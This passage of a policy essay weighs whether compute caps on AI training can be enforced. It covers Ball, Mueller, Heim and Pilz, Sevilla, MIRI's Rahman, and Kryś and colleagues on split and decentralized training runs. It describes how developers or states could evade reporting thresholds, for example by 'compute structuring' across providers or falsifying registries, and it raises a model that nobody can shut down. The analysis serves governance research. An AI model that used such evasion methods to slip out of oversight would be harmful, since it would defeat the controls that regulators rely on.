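Ball thinks no fixed compute threshold will keep working. As chips get cheaper, the threshold covers more small firms each year, and regulators have to raise it to spare them. But developers also get more out of the same compute, so models below the raised threshold soon match the ones that originally worried regulators. He points out that GPT-4 launched in March 2023 with 1.8 trillion parameters, and that 18 months later models with 8 billion parameters matched it on key benchmarks.

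Splitting a run makes the threshold even easier to avoid, because some rules apply it to each customer at a single data centre. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor had just vetoed, would have made data centres check the identity of customers who bought enough compute to train a model covered by the bill. A run divided among several facilities might never trigger the check. Ball expected methods for splitting runs to improve because nearly everyone in the field wanted them. Large companies were short of power at any single site, universities and startups wanted to pool their chips, and Chinese developers had fewer chips to work with.

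He acknowledged that nobody knew at the time whether one run could span data centres with different owners, how many sites it could use, how far apart they could be, or whether it could mix types of chip. Developers have since settled most of these questions in favour of his argument, at least for models of moderate size. Covenant-72B pooled chips from many owners, and Google's runs have spanned distant regions and mixed types of chip. It is still unclear how many sites a run can use for large models.

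Ball's dilemma is a better objection to reporting laws than to a cap like MIRI's. It depends on regulators wanting to spare small firms and raising the threshold repeatedly for their sake. MIRI would keep its cap where it is, ban research into using compute more efficiently, and register chips instead of relying on data centres to check customers. Ball's alternative, set out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), is to regulate large AI developers as companies rather than regulate particular models. This makes sense for well-known firms, but it does little about a developer nobody has identified.

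A reader of Hyperdimensional accepted Ball's technical point but drew nearly the opposite conclusion. The reader argued that any rule needs a way to deal with people who refuse to follow it, and that shutting off a company's data centre is much better than jailing its staff. Ideas and people who work for a foreign military are hard to control, the reader added, whereas chips have no rights to respect. If split training makes chips hard to control, then in the reader's view it weakens almost every enforceable form of AI governance, not just thresholds. Thresholds also exempt everyone below them, and Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, from the same autumn, called them the best tool available for reducing the burden of regulation.

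Ball gave other reasons to oppose a ban on superintelligence in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a late-2025 debate that Shapira hosted. He doubts that lawmakers could define superintelligence without also banning systems people would want. He also worries that only an officially approved group could then do the research, which would create a monopoly or a global cartel of governments. Tegmark, the MIT physicist who argued for the ban, replied that a law needs no definition if companies have to show that a system's harms are acceptably small, as drug makers do. A compute cap also avoids the definition problem, because inspectors only have to count operations, but it doesn't address the worry about a monopoly.

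### Milton Mueller on controlling computing itself

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, would reject a compute cap even if inspectors could find every chip. He sets out his case in a July 2024 working paper, *Rethinking AI Governance*, and a later journal version, *It's Just Distributed Computing*. Mueller regards AI as a general function of networked computers, present in primitive forms since the 1950s, not as a separate technology. He divides the system behind it into data, computing power, networks and software. After examining five proposals for governing AI, he concludes that authority over AI capabilities requires control of all four, which means "total control of distributed computing". He would regulate specific applications instead.

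MIRI's draft supports him on three of the four, since it covers chips, the links between them and software. But "total control" is an exaggeration, because the rule exempts anyone with 16 H100s or fewer and five companies own most of the AI chips.

Mueller's argument about enforcement is harder to answer. He doesn't expect the United States, China, Russia, India, Israel and the European Union to trust each other enough to stop, or to let rivals inspect their most advanced systems. Even if inspectors could reliably detect cheating, he says, complying governments could not make a large country stop.

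His group, the Internet Governance Project, repeated the point in June 2026 in *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause*, after Anthropic said the world should have the option of slowing or pausing frontier AI and promised research on the systems a credible pause would need. The group replied that research on verification might help but doesn't address the main obstacle. It had once promoted a neutral international body to establish who was behind cyberattacks, and learned that rival states are very reluctant to commit to such an institution.

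Much of this depends on how dangerous governments believe AI is. The Internet Governance Project disputes that self-improving software will lead to an autonomous, all-powerful system. A government that shared this view would have little reason to let foreign inspectors in. Scher and colleagues expect states to sign the treaty only once many people fear superintelligence, so they could accept most of what Mueller says about governments today and still think the treaty is worth preparing.

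In a 2026 Astral Codex Ten post, Scott Alexander responded to critics who had called Plan A's chip tracking an "Orwellian dystopia". Their objection was similar to Mueller's, though Alexander wasn't replying to Mueller. He recalled a Washington insider who complained that whenever he suggested an obvious regulatory framework, technology people told him only a world dictatorship could enforce it.

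Some of Alexander's readers doubted that a law could distinguish AI chips from ordinary ones. One Astral Codex Ten commenter called AI chips "omni-use", meaning that they are only somewhat optimized versions of things billions of people already own. Others answered that a chip's specifications show what it is for, and that training on ordinary graphics cards costs perhaps ten times as much. Another reader objected that ordinary hardware will eventually be able to train models considered dangerous today. As a fallback, Plan A suggests that if production of consumer hardware looked set to grow to about twice its current level, governments might need to limit it with tradable permits, redesign consumer chips so that they can't train AI, or do both.

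One commenter would accept controls only on hardware too powerful to run from an ordinary 120-volt socket. MIRI's threshold meets that condition, since 16 H100s need more than eight times the power such a socket supplies. A threshold of one H100-equivalent would not, because a home computer with three RTX 4090s would exceed it, and those cards draw only about 1.35 kilowatts. If better algorithms forced the threshold down that far, Mueller's description would fit much better than it does now.

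### Those who expect large runs to stay visible

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance, argue in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* (2025) that the fears are overstated. Only about a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity to train a frontier model, even if they spread the work over many locations, so governments have few buyers to watch. Cloud companies know which customers rent large amounts of compute, and could share that information to catch someone who splits a run among several providers. The sites would still be too big to hide, and connecting them would require conspicuous fibre-optic construction. Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, added that training a frontier model on a network of ordinary computers is almost impossible.

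Most of this still holds for the largest runs. The point about fibre has weakened, since Google's run across four regions used links of only a few gigabits per second. The point about cost depends on scale. Transformer says only a handful of giants and cloud companies could afford to build many small data centres, but Rahman's design for 10^25 FLOP costs $31 million, which many other firms could afford. The article also warned that reinforcement learning might remove the need for large sites and fast links. That looks like a more serious problem now that researchers have worked out how a government could use its declared chips to support a hidden run.

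Jaime Sevilla, who wrote Epoch AI's December 2025 forecast, is more impressed by the technology, but he too expects that decentralized networks won't reach the frontier this decade. Epoch AI put the largest active network at 9×10^17 FLOP/s, about 300 times less than a frontier data centre. The real gap was probably more than 4,000 times, because training Covenant-72B on that network took 4.8×10^23 FLOP over about 80 days, an average of only 7×10^16 FLOP/s.

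Sevilla thinks decentralized networks may not trail far behind the frontier, because algorithms and hardware keep improving. He also thinks they could produce larger open models than would otherwise exist, beyond the reach of rules based only on monitoring large data centres. His position is much more reassuring for someone who only wants to control the frontier than for someone trying to enforce a cap of 10^24 FLOP.

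### MIRI's answer

Rahman credits Sevilla's reviews with inspiring his simulator, but he measures the gap against both MIRI's cap and the frontier, and he is more worried than Sevilla. In April 2026 he wrote for MIRI that an evader was highly unlikely to keep a distributed run secret. In a paper the following month, he called the enforcement gap "actively growing" and the existing technical countermeasures insufficient. He notes that evasion is too expensive to be attractive now, but that a developer constrained by a strict regulation might be willing to pay for it.

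He still thinks governments can close the gap. A registry, a memory limit, whistleblowers, inspections and ordinary intelligence work would together, he writes, let AI governance "continue without loopholes". That claim is stronger than his own ratings support, since none of the four measures he formally recommends rates above "medium" against a state. He also says no single tool defeats a determined state.

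His case depends on the measures overlapping, so that an evader who gets past one still faces another. That is plausible for a company with hundreds of nodes but less so for a state, because the measures would tend to fail together. A government that wants to cheat can falsify the registry, choose loyal staff and delay the inspectors.

### Three problems that need different answers

Kryś and colleagues complained in July 2025 that policy debates confuse training by a company across many sites that it coordinates itself with training by a community that pools its hardware and has nobody in charge. The methods are much the same, but a regulator would have to deal with different people.

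The most familiar way to avoid reporting is "compute structuring", in which a customer divides a run among several cloud providers so that none of them sees enough to report it. Janet Egan, one of the co-authors, had earlier proposed with Heim that providers add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of the legal threshold, without looking at the customer's code. Ansari points out that this is straightforward within one company but hard across several. Programs that recognize training from power and network data have reached 95% accuracy in cooperative tests, but they do worse when a customer spreads the work over several providers. Requiring providers to share their records would help, but Kryś and colleagues think work on such schemes is too slow.

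Decentralized training could also spread capabilities to more people. Today most people who want their own powerful model download one that a company has released. If companies stopped releasing them, a decentralized network could train a replacement, and the later stages of training suit slow connections especially well. Kryś and colleagues think governments may not need to intervene if such networks stay far behind the frontier and society develops good enough defences.

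They worry more about the possibility of a model that nobody can shut down. A downloadable model still needs specialised chips to serve many users, and those chips are mostly in data centres that a government can reach. A network whose members coordinate directly with each other would have no operator that a government could order to stop and no building it could close. No training network had reached that point by July 2025, and none of the large runs since then has either, though Covenant's projects survived the departure of the team that built them.

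In their view, chips remain just as important. Low-communication methods change where a developer can put the chips, but a good model still needs as many, and large companies can adopt any method that works. They therefore still support export controls and suggest extending them to cover the networking equipment inside a node and the speed of a chip's memory.

### Builders who want less central control

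The people building decentralized networks see much of this gap as the purpose of the technology. They want collectively owned models that rival those of the big companies, so that a few firms or governments can't decide who gets to use advanced AI. Some also hope to train on private data, such as recordings from cars, without the owners having to hand it over. The most prominent startups had raised about $145 million by mid-2025, according to Kryś and colleagues.

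Developers of decentralized training have fallen short of their ambitions. Prime Intellect aimed to match OpenAI's o3 by the end of 2025, but it trained its larger model of that year, INTELLECT-3, in a centralized setting. Brukhman (2026), an advocate of decentralized networks, describes them in *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* as a third competitor that is closing the gap faster than either the United States or China. The networks' recent growth doesn't support his claim, since it has been no faster than the frontier's.

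The builders' moral argument depends on whether concentrated control over AI is more dangerous than AI that nobody can stop, not on whether they catch up. Not all of them dismiss the second danger. Alexander Long of Pluralis named it the "no-off problem", and nobody in the field has a clear solution. Better detection wouldn't settle this dispute, because a registry that worked perfectly would make both the builders and Mueller more worried about concentrated power.

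### Four questions behind the disagreement

People who think some form of compute control can work are asking it to do very different things. The table compares five of them.

| Position | Who might cheat | What they want to control | For how long | What they would accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heim and Pilz | Companies and cloud customers | Frontier runs | For now | Governments know who has the chips |
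| Sevilla | Small firms running open networks | Frontier runs | This decade | Some smaller models escape |
| MIRI | Companies and states | Runs above 10^24 FLOP | Until superintelligence can be built safely | Almost no violations |
| Plan A | A rival state | Capabilities, mainly through algorithms | 2029 to 2040 | A secret programme that stays far behind |
| Larsen and Dean | AI companies | Share of compute spent on better models | About a year | Small errors in company reports |

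Splitting a training run is mainly useful to a private group that has to hide from its own government. A state has less need to split one, because outsiders might not find even a large secret site on its territory. A state's hidden chips are therefore the bigger problem for a treaty, and better rules about networks of small nodes would do little to address them. Volunteer networks are the easiest to stop as long as they recruit in public, but they would become much harder to stop if they could run without an operator.

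**What scale is dangerous.** Sevilla and Rahman can both be right, since a network that is hopelessly far from the frontier can still exceed a cap of 10^24 FLOP. What matters then is how soon a small run becomes as dangerous as a large one is today, and Ball's point about efficiency bears directly on that:

> years until a run 100 times smaller is as good = log(100) ÷ log(yearly gain from algorithms)

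If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, a run of 10^24 FLOP will match a present-day run of 10^26 in about four years. At the 50% annual improvement that Rahman assumes under MIRI's agreement, it will take about eleven years. The case for ignoring small runs therefore holds for much less time if nobody slows algorithmic research.

A short pause leaves little time for a small hidden run. Rahman's two-node design needs two years, and after one year it would have done about 6×10^23 FLOP, still under MIRI's cap. Larsen and Dean estimate that letting companies use at most 15% of their compute to improve capabilities, starting in January 2027, would cause a one-year delay in an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself. They consider that too short to prevent disaster and would use the year to set up something more durable, such as Plan A or MIRI's agreement. A cap that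 must last for decades would eventually benefit from chips with built-in licences, but it would also have to cope with better home hardware and chip factories in more countries.

Larsen and Dean think thorough auditing could keep the error in companies' reports to about 6%, even if the companies tried hard to cheat. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, a firm with a limit of 15% might secretly reach 21%, which would weaken the slowdown without ending it. But their audits cover only declared compute, so they wouldn't find hidden chips.

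A violation of MIRI's cap could matter much more. Suppose a secret developer trains one model with 10^25 FLOP, using the same algorithms as everyone else. Legal developers, limited to 10^24 FLOP, would need algorithms ten times as efficient to catch up, which would take about two years at the current rate of improvement and nearly six at the slower rate. Slowing research on algorithms keeps the cap useful for longer, but it also makes a single successful violation more valuable.
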